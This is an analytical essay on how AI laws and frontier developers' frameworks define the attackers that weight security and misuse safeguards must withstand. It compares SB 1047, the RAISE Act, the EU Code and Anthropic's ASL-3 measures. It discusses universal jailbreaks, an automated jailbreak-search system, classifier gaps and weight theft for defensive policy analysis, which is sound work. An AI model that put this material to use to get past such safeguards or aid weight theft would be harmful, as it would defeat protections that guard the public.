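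How well this works will depend partly on who performs the audits. The law requires access to people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models" but doesn't separately require expertise in computer security. Someone who is good at testing filters may have little experience protecting a data centre. An auditor without that experience could confirm that an encryption policy exists but miss a flaw in how the company stores the keys.

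Auditing may also influence what companies write. An auditor can fairly easily check a promise to encrypt every copy of the weights, but would find it much harder to check a promise to stop a ten-person criminal group for several months. The second check might require commissioning a realistic attack, and even if that attack failed, some doubt would remain. A company that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to list its controls without naming the attackers they are meant to stop. That would make the framework easier to audit but less useful for comparing misuse with theft.

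Illinois also requires large developers to publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to check. If companies included attacker descriptions in a common form, researchers could compare them automatically across models and years. The act doesn't require those descriptions, but the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers it, can recommend changes to the act in an annual report due from 2029. By then, the agency should have at least one round of audits to draw on.

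## Earlier drafts that named the attacker

Three earlier texts were more explicit about attackers than the rules that replaced them. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act each covered unauthorised access and misuse in one clause, with the same wording about sophisticated attackers applying to both. Neither bill included a measure of that sophistication. The third draft of the EU Code used RAND's SL3 as its measure, but only for theft.

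| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | RAISE Act as first passed (New York, June 2025) | EU Code, third draft (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | "Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" | "Sophisticated actors" | "Well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries," including insiders |
| Same attackers for theft and misuse | Yes, though "misuse" may not include customers | Yes | No, theft only |
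| Measure of strength | None | None | RAND SL3 "or equivalent" |
| Qualifying words | "Reasonable," "appropriate" | "Reasonable," "appropriately reduce" | "State-of-the-art," "designed to thwart" |
| Later wording | SB 53: "internal or external parties" | 2026 amendment: "internal or external parties" | Final glossary: ten professionals, several months, €1 million |

### One list of attackers in SB 1047

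SB 1047 applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model," including risks from the sophisticated actors in the table. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) is an archived copy of the bill's full text.

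The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can attack in several ways, such as hacking, physical entry and deception. The definition wasn't limited to states, so on RAND's scale it could fit anyone from a crime syndicate (OC3) to a top-priority state operation (OC5). Security strong enough to stop a crime syndicate may do very little against an OC5 operation.

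Even so, the clause would have made a practical difference for the company in the earlier example, whose filters are meant to withstand ten specialists with several million dollars but whose weight security is meant to stop only individual criminals. SB 53 allows the company to publish this gap without closing it. Under SB 1047, the company would have had trouble counting the ten specialists as sophisticated actors when it designed its filters and ignoring them when it secured its weights, so it would have had to explain why its weight security was reasonable and appropriate against them.

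This assumes that "misuse" included misuse by customers, which is uncertain. The clause was about cybersecurity and applied before training, when a model has no customers. The bill's separate duty to take reasonable care over safeguards before release named no attackers. These points support a narrow reading, in which "misuse" meant misuse by intruders and staff. But the word would add little if it covered only people who had already gained unauthorised access, and "administrative" and "technical" protections could easily include vetting users and monitoring their accounts.

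The duty on safeguards dealt with theft differently. It covered a model's "derivatives" as well as the model, and the definition of a derivative began with an unmodified copy. The cybersecurity clause applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled, but the duty on safeguards had no such limit, so read literally it extended to a stolen copy. The developer also had to describe how its tests assessed later modifications, including "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model." This would have been hard to do without considering what someone could do with the model after stealing it and training away its refusals.

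None of this set a level of protection. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. If all those companies secured their weights at SL2, SL2 might have looked reasonable.

The bill would have required a state agency to issue guidance by 2027, including "more specific components of, or requirements under" these duties, and the agency could have used it to name SL3 or SL4. A new nine-member board, with seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction and in critical-infrastructure cybersecurity, would have had to approve the guidance. But developers would only have had to "consider" applicable guidance, so the phrase about sophisticated actors might never have had a binding minimum.

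### Whether anyone can stop a patient attacker

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called this phrase the bill's biggest flaw. It argued that nobody can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because both software and people have weaknesses. It cited the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that attackers can get into even the most heavily fortified networks. It added that the bill's annual audit would have given attackers another way in, since few employees would hesitate to open an attachment from their auditor. The post recommended that lawmakers start with the companies that sell security software, whose licence terms disclaim liability when the software fails.

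One commenter replied that the bill required appropriate protections and didn't make a developer liable whenever an attacker succeeded. The bill's text supports this reading. AGORA's copy of the clause also includes the word "reasonable," which is missing from the version in the post and makes the duty even milder.

A later comment predicted that investigators would almost certainly blame the lab after a breach. This is a better objection, because after a theft investigators know exactly how the thief got in, and the precaution that would have prevented it will seem obvious. A developer facing a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of its training compute would have reason to worry about being judged this way.

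However, this is a reason to describe the attacker more precisely. If the law had named SL3, a developer could have shown that it built its security to that level and that the thief was a foreign intelligence service with far greater resources. The term "sophisticated actors" doesn't provide that defence, and it also lets a careless company argue that its modest precautions were appropriate.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

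Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted adaptable rules based on empirical evidence. His reasons had little to do with attackers, and the message doesn't mention the cybersecurity clause.

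Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill amid broader concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom had told a technology conference earlier that month that the proposal could have "a chilling effect on the industry," CBS News reported.

Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the veto message point by point. He denied that the bill restricted basic functions, and he did not believe that Newsom really thought it wasn't comprehensive enough.

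Newsom's point about basic functions is a weak argument against weight security in particular. A thief who copies a model gets the same file whether the developer was using it to sort e-mail or to design proteins. How the model is used matters much more for filters, because a model that only sorts e-mail gives its users few chances to ask about pathogens. The cybersecurity clause also already varied with each model's risks. His point about smaller models is stronger, since a smaller model could be well worth stealing. But SB 53, which he signed in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

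The veto kept SB 1047's wording from becoming law, but it doesn't explain why SB 53 left out the sophisticated actors. SB 53 probably omitted them because it replaced duties of care with duties to disclose, and there is less need to specify whom protection should stop when a law requires no particular level of it. This is an inference from the two texts; neither Newsom nor the legislature gave this reason.

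### "Sophisticated actors" in New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed on 12 June 2025, used a similar phrase. It required large developers to implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a model. The protocol had to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access to, or misuse of, the frontier models" leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors."

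Here "misuse" more clearly included misuse by customers. The protocol was due before deployment, when a developer is about to get customers, and it also had to cover tests of whether the model could be misused or modified. A company with strong misuse filters but weak security for its model weights would therefore have had to describe, in the same part of one document, what it was doing about sophisticated actors who tried to steal the weights or misuse the model.

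But New York's bill left the level of protection even more open than California's did. It didn't define sophisticated actors, and its protections only had to reduce the risk of theft and misuse "appropriately," while SB 1047's were meant to "prevent" both. Suppose a developer's measures cut a crime syndicate's yearly chance of stealing the weights from 20% to 15%. That reduces the risk by a quarter, but the clause doesn't specify whether a quarter is appropriate.

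Other parts of the act would have helped to answer that. A large developer had to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not deploy a model that created such a risk. Critical harm included harm from the developer's storage of a model. If a third person, such as a thief, had inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct counted only if it was a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable consequence, and the harm could have been prevented or reduced through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols." Because this test covered both weight security and safeguards against misuse, excellent filters would not have excused a developer if better security would have prevented the harm.

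An earlier print of the New York State Senate bill also contained the phrase about sophisticated actors. That print required an annual independent audit and a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The bill that passed kept the phrase but dropped both requirements, which were the provisions most likely to show whether a company took the threat of such attackers seriously.

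### How California's wording replaced it

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes. Hochul's opening proposal for those changes was nearly identical to SB 53 and amounted to a complete rewrite, according to City & State New York (2025). The amendment passed the Senate 58 to 1 in January 2026 and the Assembly in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

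The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the 2025 article and split the shared clause in two. One item now covers mitigations for catastrophic risks and names no attackers. The other covers practices for securing unreleased weights against "internal or external parties." The amendment also removed the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk, and Morrison Foerster notes that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It made the law stricter in one respect, lowering the threshold for a critical disaster from at least 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

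Hochul gave her reasons in her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*. She complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said the agreed changes would include frameworks with "standardized criteria." The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate across state lines.

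The complaint about specificity is fair for the phrase "sophisticated actors". But the replacement is less specific about attackers, because "internal or external parties" covers everyone. The new law standardises only the subjects a framework must address. A definition that specified the attacker's team size and budget would have met Hochul's objection better.

Alignment between the two states' laws is a stronger reason, since a company that must satisfy two differently worded laws may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on security. But two states can align on any text, including a stricter one. City & State New York reports that SB 53 became law after significant changes that AI developers had sought, so New York was adopting wording that the industry had already influenced. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the act's sponsors,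 Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, presented the result as a victory despite millions of dollars in lobbying.

None of these statements contains an objection to naming sophisticated actors. The phrase probably disappeared because California's text, which New York took as its base, didn't contain it.

### SL3 as a minimum in the EU's third draft

The independent experts who wrote the EU Code named a level on RAND's scale in their third draft. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) had signatories commit to security "designed to thwart" well-resourced non-state adversaries and insiders, including AI systems, and meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent." The commitment covered the weights, training data, training code and research know-how.

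The draft's commitment on safeguards required them to be proportionate and state-of-the-art but named no attacker, so developers could decide whom to test them against. If the drafters had used the same adversary for safeguards as for model-weight security, developers would have had to test their safeguards against a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and about $1 million. That would have been a demanding and fairly clear test for cyberattacks. It would have needed adapting for biological weapons, because RAND's scale mainly ranks attackers by their skill at breaking into systems.

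METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of how the two commitments might have looked in a company's own document. METR's *Safety Security Framework* lists security mitigations "meeting at least RAND SL3." Its entry on safeguards lists training data filtering, input and output monitoring, and safety training, without specifying an attacker.

The phrase "or equivalent" would have let a company use another scale and argue that its level matched SL3. RAND's list of SL3 measures was not a compliance regime, so a company could not have proved that it had reached SL3 by implementing every measure, and the AI Office could not have proved otherwise by finding one missing. Security "designed to" thwart an attacker could also fail to stop one.

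The draft required signatories to implement measures in line with at least SL4 if they "reasonably foresee security threats from RAND OC4-level adversaries," meaning the standard operations of leading state institutions. A company could have denied foreseeing such threats, but if it admitted them, it would have known which security level to aim for. The final Code includes a similar condition, "other expected threat actors," but doesn't attach a level to it.

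### Why the label disappeared

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December 2024. The drafters were already working on proportionality then, according to the opening statement of *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft drew 336 submissions, and some respondents found its security measures too prescriptive. Oliver and colleagues explained that they responded with an "outcome-based approach," which set SL3 as the goal and turned the specific measures into illustrative examples. After comments about proportionality, they also let companies prioritize riskier models, such as later versions in a training run.

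Naming the attacker let a company choose its own tools, as long as they stopped an SL3 attacker. The final Code restricted that choice somewhat by making the objectives in Appendix 4 mandatory, while giving developers some flexibility in setting the goal. For instance, an internal register of every copy of the weights was only an example in the third draft, but the final Code requires it or something that achieves the same objective. Each developer can now write its own Security Goal, above a minimum that describes nearly the same outside attacker as SL3.

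There seems to be no published explanation for this last change, so any account is partly guesswork. The final glossary keeps RAND's figures for people, time and money, which suggests that the drafters accepted RAND's description of the attacker but had doubts about the label. They may not have wanted European obligations to depend on an American organisation's report, which RAND could revise without EU approval. Companies may also have objected to a fixed level.

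The drafting principles don't settle whether the Code should name a level such as SL3. Oliver and colleagues wanted measures specific enough for companies to know how to meet them, which favours naming a level. They also wanted to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics," and SL3 could count as one. But they encouraged references to outside sources such as consensus standards, so that the Code could keep up as those sources changed.

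### The choice between vague and precise attackers

Specifying the attacker precisely has drawbacks that the recorded objections only partly cover. Figures for an attacker's budget and team size go out of date as AI makes attacks cheaper. A uniform level can also be excessive for a model that would be of little use to a thief, and unaffordable for a small company. It may encourage companies to aim for the label and do no more. Attackers can also learn from a published level how much effort might be enough, although a minimum reveals less than a company's actual target would.

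A vague phrase avoids most of these problems, but it leaves a regulator or court to decide later how much protection is enough, perhaps after a theft. The EU drafters noted that some mitigations, particularly for security, can take up to a year to implement. A precise standard lets a company start that work early, which is harder to do when a court will define the standard later.

Lawmakers could also have required consistency without naming any attacker, by making each developer protect its weights against every group that it says its safeguards can stop. Such a clause would contain no figures that could become outdated, and it would adjust to each model and each company's claims. Newsom's complaint about basic functions and the European complaints about prescriptive measures would be weak objections to it.

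The weakness of this approach is that a company could comply by making weaker claims about its filters. A developer that had promised to stop state-backed groups might promise only to stop amateurs, without changing its filters or its security against theft. Lawmakers would still need to set a minimum for at least one of the two duties, and the third draft of the EU Code shows that they could have set one for security against theft.

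## Which attackers developers say they can withstand

Lawmakers dropped from their drafts a single attacker for all developers to plan for, so each developer now chooses its own. Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from documents the companies publish, which are incomplete. A company that signed the EU Code sends its Security Goal to the AI Office, and that document may name attackers that the company's public framework leaves out.

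Anthropic has published the most detail, in two kinds of document with different legal force. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it released a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulatory requirements. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and describes how Anthropic protects its model weights. Anthropic's announcement of the framework doesn't name any attackers. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. That policy and its accompanying reports describe attackers in some detail. California can enforce the promises in the compliance framework, but probably not promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, unless those promises are misleading.

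### What five developers declare

The Anthropic entry in the table below describes the company's position in mid-2026. The other companies' entries come from their 2025 frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions current in November 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The companies may have changed their wording since.

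Most frameworks identify misusers indirectly, through capability thresholds. A company writes that it will add safeguards once a model could help a certain kind of person cause serious harm. This is weaker than claiming the safeguards will stop that person, so the fourth column lists the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

| Developer and date | Attackers that weight security should stop | Attackers excluded | Misusers the safeguards are meant for | Do the lists match? |
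|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and August 2026 | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states using novel attack methods | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, well-resourced teams | Largely for the first group; not for teams with a capable state behind them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not stated; the framework lists controls | Not stated | For known biological and chemical weapons, novices with basic relevant training | Impossible to tell |
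| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Roughly those of RAND's SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks; higher levels for automated AI research | None by name, but SL2 doesn't cover crime syndicates or states | For weapons, people with low to medium resources | Doubtful |
| Meta, July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Low- and moderate-skill actors for some weapons, high-skill actors for worse ones | Impossible to tell |
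| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | States, by implication | No level of skill or resources stated | Impossible to tell |

On the RAND scale, which Google DeepMind uses, the SL2 attacker is one capable person with up to $10,000 and several weeks. A group with "medium" resources could easily have more than that and hire a better hacker. Google DeepMind doesn't define "medium" in dollars, though, so the mismatch is likely but not certain.

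xAI's phrase describes an attacker's will more than the attacker's ability. A bored teenager and a crime syndicate with a million dollars can both be motivated non-state actors. If xAI means all of them, it has set itself a target at least as high as SL3 against outsiders, but an official who wanted to hold it to that would have to argue from a single phrase.

OpenAI and Meta do not say which attackers they can withstand, so outsiders cannot use these texts to compare their weight security with their safeguards against misuse. Both companies may still protect their weights very well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, treats weight security and deployment mitigations as separate components. Companies that write about them separately can easily overlook a mismatch between them. The twelve do not include Mistral, which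 signed the EU Code.

Anthropic was unusually clear about this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that Anthropic's security standard clearly defined which threat actors were in scope and which were not. This also let critics hold the company to its commitments.

### The safeguards in Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combined a standard for deployment safeguards with one for weight security. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it hadn't established that it was.

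Anthropic designed the safeguards against individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wanted to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After consulting biosecurity specialists, it concluded that a model would mostly help such people through repeated conversations over a long period. Making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and attempts often fail at one or more difficult steps, so a single forbidden answer, such as the chemical formula of sarin, would make little difference.

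Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's protections, because someone who has one can keep asking questions for months. The company gave lower priority to jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, since such a model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

The main defence was classifiers, language models that acted as real-time filters. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of three kinds of use: prohibited, clearly harmless, and potentially legitimate but related to its threat models. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything they had missed, and a bounty programme paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks. When a new universal jailbreak appeared, Anthropic planned to generate many variations of it and retrain the classifiers within days or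 weeks.

The company did not claim this was perfect. Testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified fixes for them. Vetted customers could also get exemptions from some of the blocking, though monitoring would continue.

### The attackers ASL-3 left out

Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." It counted hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams among the attackers it should stop. It included state-sponsored groups only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, which would probably cover a mass phishing campaign that happened to reach an Anthropic employee.

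The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, for example with a new attack method or by compromising an employee. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that had the resources or backing of a state and could exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The report also puts "advanced persistent threat" attackers out of scope, a class that SB 1047 would have required developers to consider.

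Anthropic divided insiders by their access. A "basic" insider, such as an accountant, had no access to the systems that process the weights and couldn't request it. A "sophisticated" insider, such as a researcher who worked on those systems, had standing access or could request temporary access. The standard covered attacks by basic insiders but excluded those by sophisticated insiders and by any insider whom a state had compromised.

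This made the written ASL-3 standard weaker than SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's SL3 attacker includes an insider with significant access. The EU Code likewise has no exception for employees with access, so the ASL-3 scope could not have served as a Security Goal by itself. In its post about signing the Code, Anthropic cited its change to the ASL-3 scope as an example of refining a policy through experience. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a broader Goal.

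Anthropic's protections also went beyond the standard's stated scope. To access the weights, an employee had to authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access was temporary. These requirements would hinder a lone researcher, even though the standard did not cover that threat. Other measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights and allowed only approved software on staff devices. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its staff worked on security, within its target of 5–10%.

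Until that month, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." According to the change log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic widened the exclusion because it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. The company expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the excluded outside attackers' ability to do harm.

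The argument about employees has a serious weakness, because it is based on how many people might steal the weights and ignores how many might then use them. One researcher who posted the weights online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic wanted to prevent. The report itself warns that theft would allow the long, unrestricted conversations that the safeguards were meant to stop.

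The ASL-3 report's two lists of attackers, one for security and one for misuse safeguards, still matched better than most. Both include an independent terrorist group with little training, so Anthropic meant to guard both routes against it. The lists no longer match if a foreign intelligence service or a researcher with access helps such a group. The safeguards were supposed to stop people with basic training whoever backed them, but the security standard did not cover some of the most useful backers.

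### The dispute over cloud providers

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host machines that hold copies of its model weights. While that version was in force, a critic argued in a public online exchange that this arrangement broke the promise, because if a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

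According to the critic, the exclusion for insiders didn't seem to apply, because the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees," which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's own staff. The exclusion for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources didn't seem to apply either. A company that owns the building can get in without an unknown software flaw, and counting Amazon and Google as such groups would make it hard to keep the total near ten.

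Someone at Anthropic replied that this threat was out of scope, and that the May 2025 change to the policy made this clear. The employee read the policy as treating anyone with authorised access as an insider, including people at a cloud provider. The employee argued that insiders pose similar security problems wherever they work, and that companies have their own reasons to vet them and limit their numbers. The employee also questioned whether cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from business partners. At this level of AI capability, the employee was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough.

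The critic answered that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers would expect it to exclude only 50 to 100. The critic agreed that such a theft was unlikely, estimating a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Another participant thought even that was far too high, because an attempt would be a serious crime and could ruin a company worth far more than the stolen model.

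The critic has the better case on the wording. The security standard contains a separate requirement for "third-party environments," which would be odd if it already treated the people there as insiders. The ASL-3 report also lists the controls required of partners, such as multi-party code review, audit logs and protection against their own insider threats. These controls should hinder a rogue technician at a cloud company, but they would do much less against its management, which controls the building, the network and probably the people who check the logs.

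Anthropic's answer is stronger on the danger, at least for the misuse that ASL-3 addressed. A cloud company that stole a competitor's model would want to learn from it or make money, not help amateurs build a weapon. But one of its employees, acting alone, might sell the weights to anyone.

The person at Anthropic promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version, and took the dispute as a sign that the policy had been too specific. Making it less specific would be a pity, since the critic could find the problem only because Anthropic had named the attackers it had in mind. None of the other four companies in the table had published enough detail for a similar challenge.

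### What replaced the ASL-3 standard in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification for the change as a collective-action problem, in which less responsible companies might take the lead if Anthropic slowed down while others didn't.

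The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer has a security standard that lists which attackers are and aren't covered. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. If a model could help a well-resourced team create new ones, the company will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use.

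The industry recommendations go much further and come close to requiring developers to assume the same attackers for misuse as for weight theft. At both weapons thresholds, and again for automated research, a developer should make a strong argument that certain people won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights." Because the argument has to cover both routes, good filters alone wouldn't be enough.

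| Threshold | People the argument must cover | Security that Anthropic expects this to need |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help with new weapons | Well-resourced threat actors | Roughly SL4 |
| Automated research | Any users, including those backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 |

The last row still contains a gap because SL4 doesn't cover leading states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate research might well be a top priority. The policy allows developers to disregard rivals bound by a credible safety regime, which would reduce the number of hostile states but probably not to zero.

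Anthropic also says that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, and promises to do so only under certain conditions, such as having a clear lead over its competitors. A well-resourced team trying to make a new weapon could therefore face safeguards that Anthropic has extended to stop such teams, but weight security that it promises only to keep at least as strong as in 2025.

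*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report of the same name, describes protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks remained out of scope, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could currently stop them. The company listed ten controls, including bandwidth limits and two-person approval, but redacted caveats on six without identifying which.

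Anthropic gave several reasons to expect the problem to get worse. It keeps adding computing sites, some with less mature security than others, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as the company vets customers more strictly and makes its models harder to copy through their answers. So better safeguards against misuse can increase the number of people who want to steal the model, and a security scope that was adequate in 2025 may no longer be.

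Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic's openness but rejected its decision to leave out state attackers. He was particularly worried about an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2, because he thought its theft would be extremely bad. He judges the danger fairly, but he doesn't answer Anthropic's point that nobody yet knows how to protect models from states. RAND's experts had also doubted that this was possible against the strongest attackers.

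Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals, updated on 19 October 2026, shows signs of progress. The company aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and has added the physical security of its own data centres to its goals. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The roadmap sets no date for protection against states, and the aim is still to stop "most attackers."

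### Whether states need the model's help

One argument for leaving out state attackers is that a government able to steal a frontier model can already do most of what the model would help it do. Anthropic used this argument in 2025 when it excluded attackers who wouldn't become meaningfully more able to do harm with the model. If the argument is right, theft by such a government adds little to the risk, and the money needed to prevent it would do more good elsewhere.

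The argument is most convincing for known chemical and biological weapons. A major power that wants one can employ trained scientists and give them laboratories, and those scientists would learn little from a model that explains standard techniques to a science graduate. Mowshowitz accepts that well-resourced groups could often manage without AI, but objects that making the work much easier still matters. He also finds the argument partly circular, since a group counts as well-resourced if it can already do the job.

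A state can also be good at hacking but poor at biology, so its intelligence service might steal a model that its weapons scientists badly need. The defence that states gain little therefore has to be made separately for each capable state and each kind of weapon.

A state programme is, almost by definition, among those with the most to gain from stealing a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. A model reaches that threshold when it can replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.

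For cyberattacks, the companies' own evidence points against the defence. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted a series of operations over six months in which attackers, including suspected state-sponsored groups, used Claude. They evidently found the model worth using, though this doesn't show how much it helped them, because an account costs little and even a small saving of time would justify it. But a state that uses Claude despite the monitoring would presumably find an unmonitored copy more useful.

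This defence is weakest for automated AI research, because a state that is behind in AI can't already do what the leading model does. Stealing the weights would give it the model and, if it had enough computing power, a way to build better ones.

### Whether the likely misusers are unskilled

The other common defence of combining strong filters with moderate weight security is that it suits the most likely misusers. Many more people have a little scientific training than have access to a state's hackers, and a developer may reasonably expect most attempts at misuse to come from the larger group. Since those people can prompt a model but can't break into a well-guarded network, the combination would be a sensible way to spend a limited budget.

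For known biological and chemical weapons, this is largely right about direct attempts, and it was the reasoning behind ASL-3. But the ASL-3 security standard still covered terrorist organisations and criminal groups, which an unskilled person might join or hire.

The defence works only if the safeguards are running when unskilled people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on the models. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors couldn't have screened out even the less capable weapons-makers the safeguards were meant to stop. A security blogger's account adds that Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

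Skill is also becoming easier to buy or automate. Anthropic built a system that searches for jailbreaks by itself and compared it with the people who had entered its bounty programme. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounty. Anthropic will use such a system to improve its defences, but someone else could build one to attack them, and an unskilled person could then use it.

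For cyberattacks the defence is much weaker, because the skills needed for misuse and for theft overlap. A criminal who wants a model to help break into hospitals may already know how to break into companies. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also analysed real attacks in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* and found patterns that challenge the habit of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication. If a beginner with a good model can do as much damage as an expert, a developer can't plan for them separately and assume that only the expert might try to steal the weights.

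The defence doesn't apply to new weapons or automated research. In both cases, the people most able to misuse the model have money, staff and often government backing, so the developer has to expect the same groups to try both to steal the weights and to get past the safeguards against misuse.

### What resale and leaks change

Both defences assume that the thief is the person who will use the model. But a thief can copy, sell or post a stolen file, and each new owner may have different skills and aims. A state that needs no help with biology could pass the weights to an armed group it supports. The state could also lose them to another thief, since its network may be less secure than the developer's.

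A small calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people would like a model's help with a known weapon, and each has a 1% chance a year of getting past the safeguards. On average, ten succeed. Now suppose that states have a 10% chance a year of stealing the weights, and that one theft in five ends with the model becoming freely available. The chance of a public leak is

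0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02,

or 2% a year. If all 1,000 people could then use the leaked model, the leak adds an average of 20 successes, twice as many as the jailbreaks. The number of people doesn't affect this comparison. Leaks matter more than jailbreaks whenever the chance of a leak is higher than each person's chance of beating the safeguards.

The example probably overstates how many people could use the model, because running a file of several terabytes takes expensive hardware. If only half of them could run it, the two routes would matter equally. But buyers wouldn't need their own hardware if a criminal ran the model and sold access to it. The NCSC described illegal resellers, which suggests that a market for this exists.

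A universal jailbreak could spread as quickly as a leaked model, but the developer can at least retrain its classifiers once it learns of the jailbreak.

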